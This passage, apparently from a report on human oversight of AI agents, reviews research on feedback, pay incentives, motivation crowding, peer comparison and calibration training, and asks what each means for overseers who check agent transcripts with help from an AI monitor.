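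The last figure rests on only 42 effects, though it would be a strong reason to have monitors explain errors as well as report them if it carried over to overseers. The researchers classified studies mainly from their abstracts and could assign a type of feedback to only about a third of the effects. High-information feedback may also have come with better teaching in other ways. The ordering of the three types is more believable than the size of the gaps, since it agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's result for correct solutions. The ordering is also consistent with the experiments in which very specific feedback made pupils rely on trial and error. Those pupils received more detail about each attempt, whereas high-information feedback adds a different kind of information.

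Feedback also had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33) than on learning (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the interventions that produced them were rewards or punishments that contained little information.

Few of these studies involved anything like a modern AI system. A 2025 meta-analysis, *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled education studies that directly compared the two. Students who received AI feedback did slightly better, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −0.11 to 0.60. The researchers conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. The interval is too wide to establish that they are equally effective, since it includes both a small disadvantage for AI and a considerable advantage.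 The comparison also can't show whether either kind is better than no feedback.

### Feedback to health professionals

Trials of feedback in hospitals and health systems are a closer match for oversight than most classroom studies, because they study experienced adults who make consequential decisions all day. In this practice, called *audit and feedback*, someone measures a professional's work over a period, compares it with a standard and reports the result. The largest collection of these trials is *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised trials that Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published in 2025 through Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane reissued the review in 2026, but it covers trials only up to June 2020.

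The recipients were doctors in 81% of the trials, and the feedback was most often about the drugs they prescribed or the tests they ordered. The usual outcome was how often recipients followed a desired practice, such as prescribing the recommended drug. Feedback raised this by a mean of 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), but the median gain was only 2.7 points.

The mean and the median differ partly because a few trials had very large gains. Suppose five trials changed the rate of desired practice by −1, 0, 2.7, 6.3 and 23 points. The median is the middle value, 2.7, and would be the same if the largest gain were 50 points. The mean is 6.2, and most of it comes from the trial with the largest gain. Another difference is that the review's median treats trials alike, while its mean comes from a meta-analysis that gives more weight to trials with more data.

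A health ministry that runs hundreds of feedback programmes and adds up the benefits would care more about the mean. A single clinic that wants to know what will probably happen should look at the median and the spread around it. A company considering feedback for its overseers is in much the same position. The middle half of the results ran from no gain to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no improvement or a decline.

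These gains are also smaller than those in education. Ivers and colleagues report that the odds of desired practice were 1.47 times as high with feedback as without it. A standard formula converts this to a d of about 0.2, half of Kluger and DeNisi's average. Even that may overstate the effect of feedback, because most of the trials combined it with something else, such as education, which more than half of the groups received. Trials with more such additions had larger effects.

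More trials have not made the typical effect larger. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* reports that an earlier version of the review covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, a re-analysis of those trials, found that the estimated effect had stabilised by 2003, after only 30 of them. Researchers kept testing whether feedback worked when they could have been comparing different versions of it.

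The 2025 review suggests that feedback produces larger gains when professionals start from a low level and when it measures their own work rather than their team's. Gains were also larger when a respected colleague was involved, when professionals could discuss the feedback, and when it came with a plan for improvement. An AI monitor can measure individuals' work and suggest a plan, but the same feedback from a monitor could achieve less if a respected colleague's involvement is part of why it works.

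Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects than feedback given once, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This could mean that doctors stop reading reports that keep arriving, or that hospitals repeat feedback when a problem is hard to fix. The analysis cannot separate these explanations. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a daily report will help more than an occasional one just because a monitor can easily produce it.

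*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a smaller meta-analysis from 2025, covers attempts to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little or no good. In six trials, audit and feedback reduced the odds of such care by 18% on average. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a 52% reduction in the odds to a 40% increase. Feedback in a new clinic could therefore work much better than average, or it could lead doctors to provide more low-value care.

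### The dispute over comparison with peers

Many feedback reports compare doctors with their colleagues. Ivers and colleagues found larger gains in trials that compared professionals with top-performing peers or a benchmark, but comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. These results appear to conflict with Kluger and DeNisi's theory, which implies that such comparisons tend to do harm, as Butler's ranked grades seemed to.

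Part of the disagreement comes from treating all comparisons as the same. Butler's grades showed pupils where they stood in their class. A doctor who learns that the best tenth of clinics follow a guideline 90% of the time receives a target that every clinic could reach. The Cochrane analysis puts benchmarks, which need not mention colleagues, in the same category as comparisons with top peers, so it cannot show whether comparison with colleagues matters. It also does not support telling overseers that they are in the bottom fifth.

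The tasks differ too. Doctors generally know how to prescribe a recommended drug or leave out an unnecessary test, but they may not have noticed how seldom they do so. A comparison may help with such familiar work, as the scores of Butler's high achievers suggested. Larger gains from comparison in these trials would be harder to explain if the doctors had been learning to interpret unfamiliar scans.

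A comparison can also be informative about the task. Suppose a doctor who prescribes antibiotics to half of all patients with coughs learns that respected colleagues prescribe them to a fifth. The doctor now knows that other doctors manage with far fewer prescriptions, which in signal detection theory is information about where to set the criterion. An overseer who flags three times as many transcripts as experienced colleagues could learn the same from a comparison, but it wouldn't tell either of them which cases they were getting wrong.

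Comparison with top peers may not have caused the larger gains. Ivers and colleagues found this result by comparing trials with one another, and a hospital that identifies its top performers may also run a better programme in other ways. They adjusted for how well professionals performed at the start and for the number of other measures in each programme, but could not adjust for everything. The review has stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether to include a peer comparison at all. Some trials randomly assigned professionals to feedback with or without one, and the results favoured including it. Those results are hard to reconcile with the view that comparison is always harmful.

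Evidence from outside medicine is weaker than it first appeared. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials examining social comparison* (Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues, 2025) pooled 79 trials with more than 1.3 million participants. The trials tried to change behaviour in areas such as health, energy use and performance by comparing participants with other people, and the effects were small but in the desired direction. However, Hoppen and colleagues had some concern about selective reporting in 84% of the trials, because few researchers had registered their plans in advance.

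Bartoš and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals Evidence Against Social Comparison*, then re-analysed the same data with a different correction for publication bias. The effect disappeared, and the corrected data gave moderate evidence that comparison has no effect on average. In a reply, *On the role of different publication bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, Hoppen and colleagues defended their original conclusion and disputed the choice of correction. Such corrections infer what unpublished studies found from patterns in the published ones, so their results depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Neither estimate should be treated as final. Both are compatible with comparison having very little effect on average, though it could still help some people and harm others.

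Comparison with strong performers is probably harmless for professionals doing familiar work, and may help a little. The trials give much less reason to expect this for an overseer who is learning to recognise difficult cases. The meta-analyses also don't show whether a ranking can cancel the benefit of useful comments, as it seemed to in Butler's experiment. A target fixed in advance would keep what may be the useful part of the comparison without involving colleagues.

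### Performance and the accuracy of judgment

All of these averages measure performance, which can improve without judgment improving. It counts as an improvement when a worker produces more parts or a doctor follows a guideline more often, but neither result distinguishes a change in sensitivity from a change in the criterion.

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics to patients who don't need them, and many feedback programmes try to reduce this. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 56 randomised trials, in which feedback reduced the total volume of antibiotics by 11% and the number of unnecessary courses that doctors started by 23%. Because unnecessary courses fell by a larger percentage than the total volume, the doctors seem to have become better at telling who needed antibiotics.

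The doctors' judgment may have improved, but the same two percentages can arise without any improvement. The table shows an invented group of 1,000 patients, half of whom need antibiotics. Feedback doesn't change the doctors' sensitivity, d′. It changes only their criterion, meaning how strong the signs of a bacterial infection must be before they prescribe.

| | Before feedback | After feedback | Change |
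|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, of 500 who need antibiotics | 450 | 424 | −6% |
| Treated, of 500 who do not | 207 | 159 | −23% |
| All patients treated | 657 | 583 | −11% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.50 | 1.50 | None |
| Criterion c | −0.53 | −0.28 | Less inclined to prescribe |

Unnecessary prescriptions fall faster than necessary ones because patients who do not need antibiotics are more often borderline cases. A slightly stricter criterion excludes many of them, while most patients who need treatment have clear enough signs to receive it anyway. In this example, 48 patients avoid a needless course and 26 go without one they needed. The doctors are no better at diagnosis, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how ill the 26 are.

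The real trials may have improved diagnosis. The two percentages also come from different sets of trials, 21 for total volume and 16 for unnecessary courses, so the contrast between them is uncertain. Researchers could find out whether diagnosis improved by also counting the patients who needed antibiotics and did not get them. Trials on low-value care would need a similar count, because a fall in unnecessary scans is an improvement only if doctors still order the necessary ones.

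With overseers, the bias would usually run in the opposite direction, because reports of missed cases encourage them to flag more. Measuring compliance can also mislead. If overseers are supposed to open the command history of every transcript, feedback could raise compliance to 100% without helping anyone recognise a bypassed restriction.

This problem affects exam results less, since pupils cannot usually raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious. In that respect, the effect of 0.51 that Wisniewski and colleagues found for learning is closer to a change in sensitivity than the Cochrane figures are. But pupils in most of these studies were learning material that somebody had taught them, and exams rarely resemble searching a thousand transcripts for twenty bad ones.

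None of these reviews reports separate results for calibration either. After feedback, overseers could catch more bad cases but become more confident that the ones they still miss are fine, and their average performance would reflect only the improvement.

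## Experiments on rewards, control and intrinsic motivation

In the education studies that Wisniewski and colleagues pooled, most of the feedback that lowered students' motivation consisted of rewards or punishments. An overseer's score can become a reward or punishment if a company uses it to decide who gets a bonus or keeps their job. The overseer then has a new reason to do well, but may lose some of their existing reasons.

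*Motivation crowding* occurs when outside rewards or control change, and usually reduce, a person's own motivation. It mainly affects *intrinsic motivation*, the desire to do something for its own sake. Organisations depend on this desire in oversight because they can't observe most of the careful work. For example, software can record that an overseer opened an agent's command history, but not whether they thought about it.

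### Two accounts of crowding

Psychologists usually explain crowding with Deci and Ryan's *self-determination theory*. According to the theory, people are more interested in an activity when it makes them feel competent and when they feel they are acting by their own choice, which Deci and Ryan call *autonomy*. Feedback can affect both. *Informational feedback* helps people see how well they are doing and how to improve. *Controlling feedback* pressures them to behave in a particular way, which weakens their autonomy.

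The same feedback can both inform and control. Suppose a monitor reports that an overseer caught 16 of 20 planted test cases and lists the four misses. If the report adds that overseers must catch at least 15 to stay on the team, the score also becomes a means of control. The theory predicts that the overseer's motivation will rise or fall depending on whether they notice the information or the control more.

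Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, illustrate the difference with a patient who often failed to take her blood pressure pills, despite her doctor's warnings and trips to the emergency room. She began taking them reliably after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best. The story is only an anecdote, but both doctors had the same goal, and only the second gave her a say in when to take the pills.

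Frey and Jegen are economists, and their own account starts from the usual economic assumption that people do more of something when it pays better. They call this the *price effect*. An outside incentive may also have an indirect effect by changing how much people want to do the work anyway. If people find the incentive controlling, their own motivation falls, and if they find it supportive, their motivation rises. Frey and Jegen apply this to commands and punishments as well as to pay. They express the combined result as

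dP\*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

P\* is the amount of work a person chooses to do, and E is the strength of the incentive. B_PE is how much the incentive changes the benefit of doing a little more work, and C_PE is how much it changes the cost. The denominator is always positive because each extra bit of work brings less benefit and takes more effort than the last, so the sign of the numerator determines whether people work more or less. The price effect makes C_PE negative, which raises the numerator, while a loss of motivation makes B_PE negative, which lowers it.

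An invented example shows how the two effects combine. An overseer reads some transcripts carefully and skims the rest. Each careful reading gives them satisfaction worth $4. The first one of the day takes effort worth 10 cents, the second 20 cents, and so on, so they stop after the fortieth. The company then offers $50 for every confirmed error. One transcript in 50 contains an error, and a careful reading always finds it, so each careful reading earns an average of $1.

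| Situation | Satisfaction per reading | Average bonus per reading | Careful readings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | $4.00 | None | 40 |
| Bonus, satisfaction unchanged | $4.00 | $1.00 | 50 |
| Bonus, satisfaction falls slightly | $3.50 | $1.00 | 45 |
| Bonus, satisfaction falls a lot | $2.50 | $1.00 | 35 |
| Bonus, satisfaction rises | $4.50 | $1.00 | 55 |
| Company withdraws the bonus after a large fall | $2.50 | None | 25 |

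When satisfaction falls from $4.00 to $2.50, B_PE is −1.50. The bonus offsets $1 of effort, so C_PE is −1.00, and the top of the fraction is −0.50. Each further reading costs 10 cents more than the last, so the bottom is 0.10, and the overseer does five fewer careful readings a day with the bonus than without it. When satisfaction falls only to $3.50, crowding still occurs, but the price effect outweighs it and the overseer does more careful readings. An experiment in which pay increases output therefore doesn't show that motivation was unharmed.

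The last row is the most worrying for a company that wants to experiment with bonuses, because if the lost satisfaction doesn't return, the overseer will carefully read fewer transcripts after the scheme is dropped than before it began. Frey and Jegen mention the familiar parallel of children who won't mow the lawn for free once their parents have started paying them.

### The dispute over rewards

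Psychologists usually test for crowding by taking the reward away. In a typical experiment, some participants receive a reward for doing an interesting puzzle and others do the same puzzle without one. The experimenter then stops offering rewards and records how long each participant chooses to continue. In oversight, the equivalent of this *free-choice* measure is how much checking an overseer does beyond what the rules require.

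Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999). They separated tangible rewards, such as money and prizes, from verbal rewards, their term for positive feedback. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, compared with no reward.

| Reward | Free-choice persistence | Interest that people reported |
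|---|---|---|
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.28 | No significant change |
| Verbal | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Tangible rewards made people less likely to continue an activity on their own, while positive feedback made them more likely to. The benefit of positive feedback was smaller for children than for college students. It also depended on how the feedback was delivered: in the few experiments that varied this, controlling praise reduced persistence.

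The result for verbal rewards seems to contradict the evidence against praise from Butler and from Kluger and DeNisi, but the reward experiments measured whether people wanted to continue, while Kluger and DeNisi measured how well people performed. An overseer could enjoy the work more after praise without getting better at it. The experiments also provide very little evidence about reports of missed cases, which would make up much of what a monitor sends.

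Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a very different conclusion in a 1994 meta-analysis. They found so little harm that Cameron and Robert Eisenberger later called the undermining effect largely a myth. According to Frey and Jegen, Deci and colleagues found several errors in this work. Cameron and Pierce had excluded nearly 20% of the relevant studies as outliers, used the wrong comparison groups and misclassified some experiments. They had also included boring tasks, on which people had no intrinsic motivation to lose.

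Cameron, Banko and Pierce then ran a new analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), which separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They found that rewards increased motivation on dull tasks and that verbal rewards increased it on interesting ones. They found harm on interesting tasks only from tangible rewards that people expected and that depended loosely, if at all, on performance. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that this analysis appeared to repeat the errors of the earlier ones.

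By this point both sides accepted that positive feedback helps and that some tangible rewards can reduce interest in an enjoyable task. They still disagreed about rewards for doing well, which would include a bonus for accurate oversight. Deci and colleagues considered such rewards harmful, while Cameron and colleagues considered them harmless or even beneficial.

The experiments suggest a reason for caution about such a bonus. Researchers often gave everyone the full reward for good performance, so participants also learned that they had succeeded. Deci and colleagues found the greatest harm to intrinsic motivation in experiments where some people received less than the maximum. A company that pays for accuracy will always pay some overseers less than others, and those overseers will learn from the smaller payment that they did worse.

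It is less certain that any of this applies to experienced adults at work. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review comparing psychological and economic research, notes that almost all the psychological experiments measured persistence at simple tasks, such as drawing or puzzles. Many of the participants were children. Reviewing transcripts is likely to be dull much of the time, and both sides of the dispute expect rewards to crowd out little intrinsic motivation when work is dull. But overseers may also review carefully because they care about preventing harm, and these experiments did not test whether a bonus weakens that motive.

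### Effects on performance

How well overseers do their job matters more to an organisation than what they do when nobody is paying them. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) looked at performance directly, pooling 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and sport, with 212,468 participants in total. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the comparison, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that intrinsic motivation could account for between about 4% and 20% of the differences in performance.

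Cerasoli and colleagues considered intrinsic motivation and incentives together and found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. They had expected this because high-quality work usually requires absorption and an open mind, while producing more of something simple mostly requires drive.

An overseer's job does not fit neatly into the categories of quantity and quality, so incentives may have a place in oversight as well as in simple tasks. Cerasoli and colleagues classified the number of errors a person detects as quantity because it is a count. A bonus might well raise that number, but it could do so just by making overseers more suspicious.

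The analysis also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives were tied directly to performance, as with a sales commission, than when they were tied to it loosely, as with a basic salary. This is a different kind of crowding from the one Deci and colleagues measured. The commission may have given uninterested people a reason to perform as well as interested ones without reducing anyone's interest in the work.

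Most of this evidence is correlational. Only five of the studies deliberately changed people's intrinsic motivation, which was too few to analyze separately. People often enjoy what they are good at, so some of the correlation may arise because performing well increases motivation.

Gneezy and Rustichini tested the effect of payment more directly in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They gave students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels, about $17, to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group of 40 students received nothing more and answered an average of 28.4 questions correctly. A second group, which also earned a tenth of a shekel (about three cents) for each correct answer, averaged 23.1. Groups that earned one shekel or three shekels per correct answer averaged 34.7 and 34.1, respectively.

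Students therefore did worse with a tiny payment than with none, but better with a larger one, as Frey and Jegen's model allows. Tripling the larger payment made no difference. Scores also varied widely within each group. Decision Science News, a blog, quotes a reanalysis in which the median student got 24 answers right at a tenth of a shekel and 37 at one shekel, a difference of 13. The scores of the middle half of the one-shekel group also spanned 13 answers. In each of the two better-paid groups, the best student got 34 more answers right than the worst.

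Dessi and Rustichini (2011) compare two explanations for the fall in performance. Students paid only a flat fee may have felt they owed a reasonable effort in return, and a price per answer may have weakened that feeling by showing exactly how little each answer was worth. Alternatively, the small payment may have suggested that the task was difficult or boring, or that the experimenter thought they had little ability. An overseer paid 50 cents for catching a dangerous action by an AI agent could draw either conclusion.

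*The importance of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation for measuring IQ*, another laboratory study, found no such conflict between motives. People spent more time on questions they liked and on questions that earned them money, and they performed better as a result. Whether they were paid seemed to matter more than how much, which is hard to reconcile with a large drop at the smallest payment.

Newer field evidence gives even less reason to expect crowding. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022), reviewed more than 100 earlier tests. They argue that experimenters typically left out some measures of performance, which might have contradicted the reported crowding, and that other influences may have affected the results. For example, people who stop working after losing a payment may be disappointed about the money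 rather than less interested in the task. In their own two-session experiment, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce paid students to taste and rate cookies, which the students were willing to do for free. They chose the task because it was enjoyable, which should have made crowding easy to find, but they found no evidence of it.

The cookie-tasting study weakens the claim that paying people for enjoyable work generally damages their performance. But tasting cookies requires no skill, and the study can't show how pay would affect people who investigate AI agents. Another field experiment, *Hidden Benefits of Reward*, found that performance pay on its own slightly reduced performance. When the experimenters added a few motivational sentences to a neutral explanation of the job, the same pay significantly improved performance. This suggests, in line with self-determination theory, that how people respond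 to an incentive depends partly on how the employer presents it.

The direct benefits of pay are also easy to overestimate. Irsova and co-authors pooled economics experiments on financial incentives and corrected for publication bias. Even in laboratory experiments, the average improvement was statistically significant but weak. If both the price effect and the crowding effect are small, a bonus may make little difference to how hard overseers work, though it could still change what they work towards.

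### Control and distrust

Control can reduce effort even when it involves no payment or punishment. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied this in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, using a game between two people called the *principal* and the *agent*. The agent started with 120 points and could give some to the principal, who started with none and received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum amount or leave the agent free to decide. Agents stated in advance how much they would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices with and without the minimum.

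A selfish agent would give only the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal facing such an agent should always impose a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld ran the game with three different minimums, each with a separate group of pairs.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average given under the minimum | Average given when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
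| 20 points | 25.4 | 17.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. With the two lower minimums, principals lost more from this reaction than they gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. Only the highest minimum was strict enough for principals to gain overall. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took control as a sign of distrust. An earlier account of the experiment, *Distrust* (2004), reports that most principals chose to trust the agent rather than impose a minimum.

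Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with the low and medium minimums three times, with 364 participants. Their results largely conflicted with the original. Agents mostly reacted only a little to control, so a principal had less to lose by imposing a minimum, and Ploner and colleagues saw more distrustful relationships develop. Their participants came from different groups of students, so attitudes to control may vary between populations, but the large losses in the original experiment are not a safe basis for predictions.

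A comparable rule in oversight might require people to open the command history of at least one transcript in ten. Overseers who used to open three in ten could then check less, either because they feel the company does not trust them or because they infer that one in ten is enough. However, employees expect some supervision, and a rule for the whole team is less insulting than a restriction that one person chooses to place on another. The game also measured only how generous people were with points. No one had to judge anything difficult, so the result is relevant to overseers' willingness to check, not to their ability to tell bad cases from good ones.

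### When a score affects pay or dismissal

None of these studies compared a private report with one used to decide pay or dismissal, and none involved people who oversee AI. Applying their findings to the choice between these two kinds of report is an inference.

Suppose a monitor tells only the overseer that they caught 16 of 20 planted test cases and shows them the evidence in the other four. Under self-determination theory, this feedback is mostly informational. The overseer can concentrate on the four cases and loses nothing by admitting that they misunderstood one. If their manager uses the score to set bonuses or choose whom to dismiss, the overseer has a reason to dispute the four cases. They also have more reason to think about their own standing, which, according to Kluger and DeNisi's theory, leaves less attention for a difficult transcript.

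It is hard to say how much intrinsic motivation the overseer would lose. The early experiments suggest a moderate loss, while the cookie experiment and the repetitions of the control game suggest little or none. The stronger objection to using the score for pay is that it gives overseers a reason to change their criterion, even if their interest in the work stays the same.

The bonus of $50 for each confirmed error shows how. An overseer who believes that a transcript has a probability q of being bad expects to earn $50 × q by flagging it. If false alarms cost them nothing, they should flag every transcript. The company could deduct $5 for each false alarm, which would make a flag worthwhile whenever

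50q > 5(1 − q)

or when q is above about 9%. With a deduction of $50, it would be worthwhile only above 50%. In each case the company's choice of payments has set the criterion, perhaps without anyone deciding how many needless investigations a missed error is worth. A threat of dismissal works in the same way, but with far more at stake. If managers hear mostly about misses, an anxious overseer will flag almost anything, and if they hear mostly about false alarms, the same person will let doubtful cases pass.

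Carefully chosen payments could be useful because overseers could learn from them how the company weighs the two kinds of mistake. That would improve the overseers' criterion, though a clear instruction might do the same without money, and overseers would not learn to recognise a bypassed restriction from either.

Scoring overseers on their agreement with the monitor would cause a worse problem. Frey and Jegen repeat the story of a girl in a violin class whose teacher introduced gold stars for time spent practising. She had been keen to try new and difficult pieces, but began playing easy ones she already knew, because those earned stars just as well. Her aim had changed from getting better to collecting stars. An overseer could similarly start predicting what the monitor will say about a transcript instead of judging whether it is bad.

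Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and that the monitor catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 30 good ones. An overseer who judged every transcript correctly would disagree with the monitor 35 times, for an agreement rate of 96.5%. A second overseer who had learned to predict all of the monitor's verdicts would agree with it 100% of the time, while missing five bad transcripts and raising 30 false alarms. If the company paid a bonus for agreement, the second overseer would earn more. Even an overseer who noticed one of the monitor's mistakes would lose money by reporting it, although the company most needs a human reviewer for the five bad transcripts the monitor missed.

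Overseers might gradually come to agree with the monitor even without a bonus, because it is their only source of feedback. A bonus gives them a reason to agree deliberately. A company that wants to pay for accuracy could score overseers on planted test cases whose answers it knows independently of the monitor, including some that the monitor gets wrong.

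## Laboratory experiments on feedback for judgment and detection

Overseers who badly want to be accurate still have to work out what they are getting wrong. This is difficult because the signs in a transcript are uncertain, bad cases are rare and shifts are long. Psychologists have studied each of these difficulties in the laboratory, mostly by telling people after each answer whether it was right. People learn surprisingly little from this feedback when the evidence is uncertain, and it can make them miss targets more often when targets are rare.

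### Uncertain evidence

In a *multiple-cue judgment task*, people use several signs, or cues, to judge something they can't observe directly. The cues are only partly reliable, some more so than others. A doctor does this when diagnosing a disease from symptoms, and an overseer does it when inferring from a deleted file, an odd command and a vague summary that an agent bypassed a restriction. In a typical experiment, people judge a long series of invented cases, and the researcher decides in advance how strongly each cue is related to the truth.

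*Outcome feedback* on such a task shows people only whether a judgment was right, or what the right answer was. *Cognitive feedback* describes how they weigh the cues and how the cues relate to the truth.

Outcome feedback can mislead people because even the best rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose 70% of the transcripts in which the agent's summary omits a command are bad, and overseers can see nothing else that separates the bad ones from the good ones. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the best rule is to flag every such transcript. The table compares an overseer who keeps to this rule with one who changes their verdict after each mistake.

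| Transcript | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad | |
| Steady overseer | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | 7 |
| Overseer who reacts to mistakes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass | 6 |

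The second overseer's mistake on transcript 4 was bad luck, but they took it as evidence against the rule. Switching happened to work on transcript 5, but it made them miss transcript 6, and a second switch made them miss transcript 10. Over a long series, this overseer flags 70% of the transcripts but chooses which ones no better than chance, so they are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the steady overseer. Real people react less mechanically than this, but any tendency to drop a good rule after an unlucky result lowers accuracy, and without feedback they would not see those results.

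The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his students separated what people know from how consistently they apply it. Their equation, in a simplified form that leaves out a term for more complicated patterns, is

r = G × R_e × R_s

Here r is the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth. R_e is how well the cues predict the truth when weighted optimally, G is how closely the person's own weighting matches the optimal one, and R_s is how consistently the person applies their own weighting. If R_e is 0.80, G is 0.95 and R_s is 0.90, r is 0.68. If outcome feedback makes the person less consistent and R_s falls to 0.70, r drops to 0.53, even though the person knows as much about the cues as before.

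Inconsistency also lowers measured sensitivity (d′). If an overseer's threshold for flagging varies randomly with a standard deviation of s, their measured d′ is their true d′ divided by √(1 + s²). With an s of 0.75, a d′ of 1.90 falls to 1.52. A manager who saw this decline might conclude that the overseer had got worse at reading transcripts and respond with even more feedback.

In *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) found that people who had information about how the cues related to the answer did worse if they also learned the outcome of every trial. They did not need the outcomes, which gave them reasons to deviate from a sound strategy.

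How far this applies to overseers depends on why they make mistakes. In the experiments, the unpredictable part of each outcome was pure chance, so there was nothing to learn from a single error. A transcript usually contains more evidence than the overseer noticed. If a monitor reports a miss and the overseer goes back and finds the command that revealed what the agent was doing, the overseer had overlooked evidence, and changing the rule may be right. If the monitor reports only that a judgment was wrong, the overseer can't tell from that alone whether they overlooked evidence or had bad luck.

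Cognitive feedback is meant to avoid this problem. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research on it in 1989. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, explain that the review divided cognitive feedback into three parts, which might read as follows in a report to an overseer:

- *Task information* is about how the cues relate to the truth: "When the summary leaves out a command, 70% of transcripts are bad. When the agent worked unusually slowly, only 2% are."
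- *Cognitive information* is about how the person uses the cues: "You flag half of the transcripts in which the agent worked slowly."
- *Functional validity information* is about how the person's judgments relate to the truth: "Your suspicion ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with what investigators later found."

The review suggested that task information produced most of the improvement. This weakens the case for personal feedback, because task information isn't about the overseer. A company could analyse its past cases once and give every overseer the same findings. Information about how an overseer weighs the cues could still help a monitor select which findings to show them.

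Extra feedback has also made judgment worse in some experiments, particularly when the cues and answers were categories, such as yes or no, instead of quantities. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, an early experiment of this kind, 972 people each judged 300 cases. Some received regular summaries in addition to the usual outcomes. None of the summaries improved performance, and all except the percentage of correct answers made it worse.

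Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, tried to explain why such feedback often fails with categories but usually helps with quantities. In three experiments, they found that it could also help with categories if it let people infer which outcome each cue favored. Many signs in a transcript are yes-or-no, such as whether an agent deleted a log. Rather than send the overseer a table of correlations to interpret, a monitor would therefore do better to state that a deleted log makes a bad transcript more likely.

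### Confidence

Calibration is easier to teach. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people state how likely they were to be right about 200 items in each of 11 sessions, and gave them comprehensive feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had a similar result.

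People may learn this quickly because the lesson is simple. Someone who sees that they were right on only 30 of the 40 items they were 90% sure about can start saying 75% when they feel that sure. But it takes a fair number of judgments to show the problem. A perfectly calibrated person who is 90% sure about each of ten verdicts will get at least two wrong about a quarter of the time, so a report on ten verdicts could easily lead an overseer to correct a fault they don't have.

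The training carried over less well to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. This may be because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. An overseer who practises on difficult transcripts may learn to lower their confidence by 15 points. If they make the same correction on an easier batch, where they feel 90% sure and are right 92% of the time, their calibration gets much worse.

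A newer study suggests that training can carry over to real predictions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory. They also compared matched students, which gives weaker evidence than a simple comparison between randomly assigned groups.

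Stone and Opel (2000) had people judge slides of artworks and compared the effects of feedback on their performance with those of information about the art. Performance feedback improved people's calibration but not their ability to tell the works apart, while information about the art improved that ability. The same probably applies to oversight. A monitor that shows overseers how often they were right at each level of confidence can help them learn when to ask for a second opinion, but they need to study examples of bypassed restrictions to get better at spotting them.

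### Long watches

Some overseers watch agents live instead of reading transcripts afterward. Watching live resembles a *vigilance task*, in which a person watches for occasional signals over a long period. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and to respond whenever it made a double jump. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. This decline largely disappeared when the experimenter told people whether they had caught or missed each jump.

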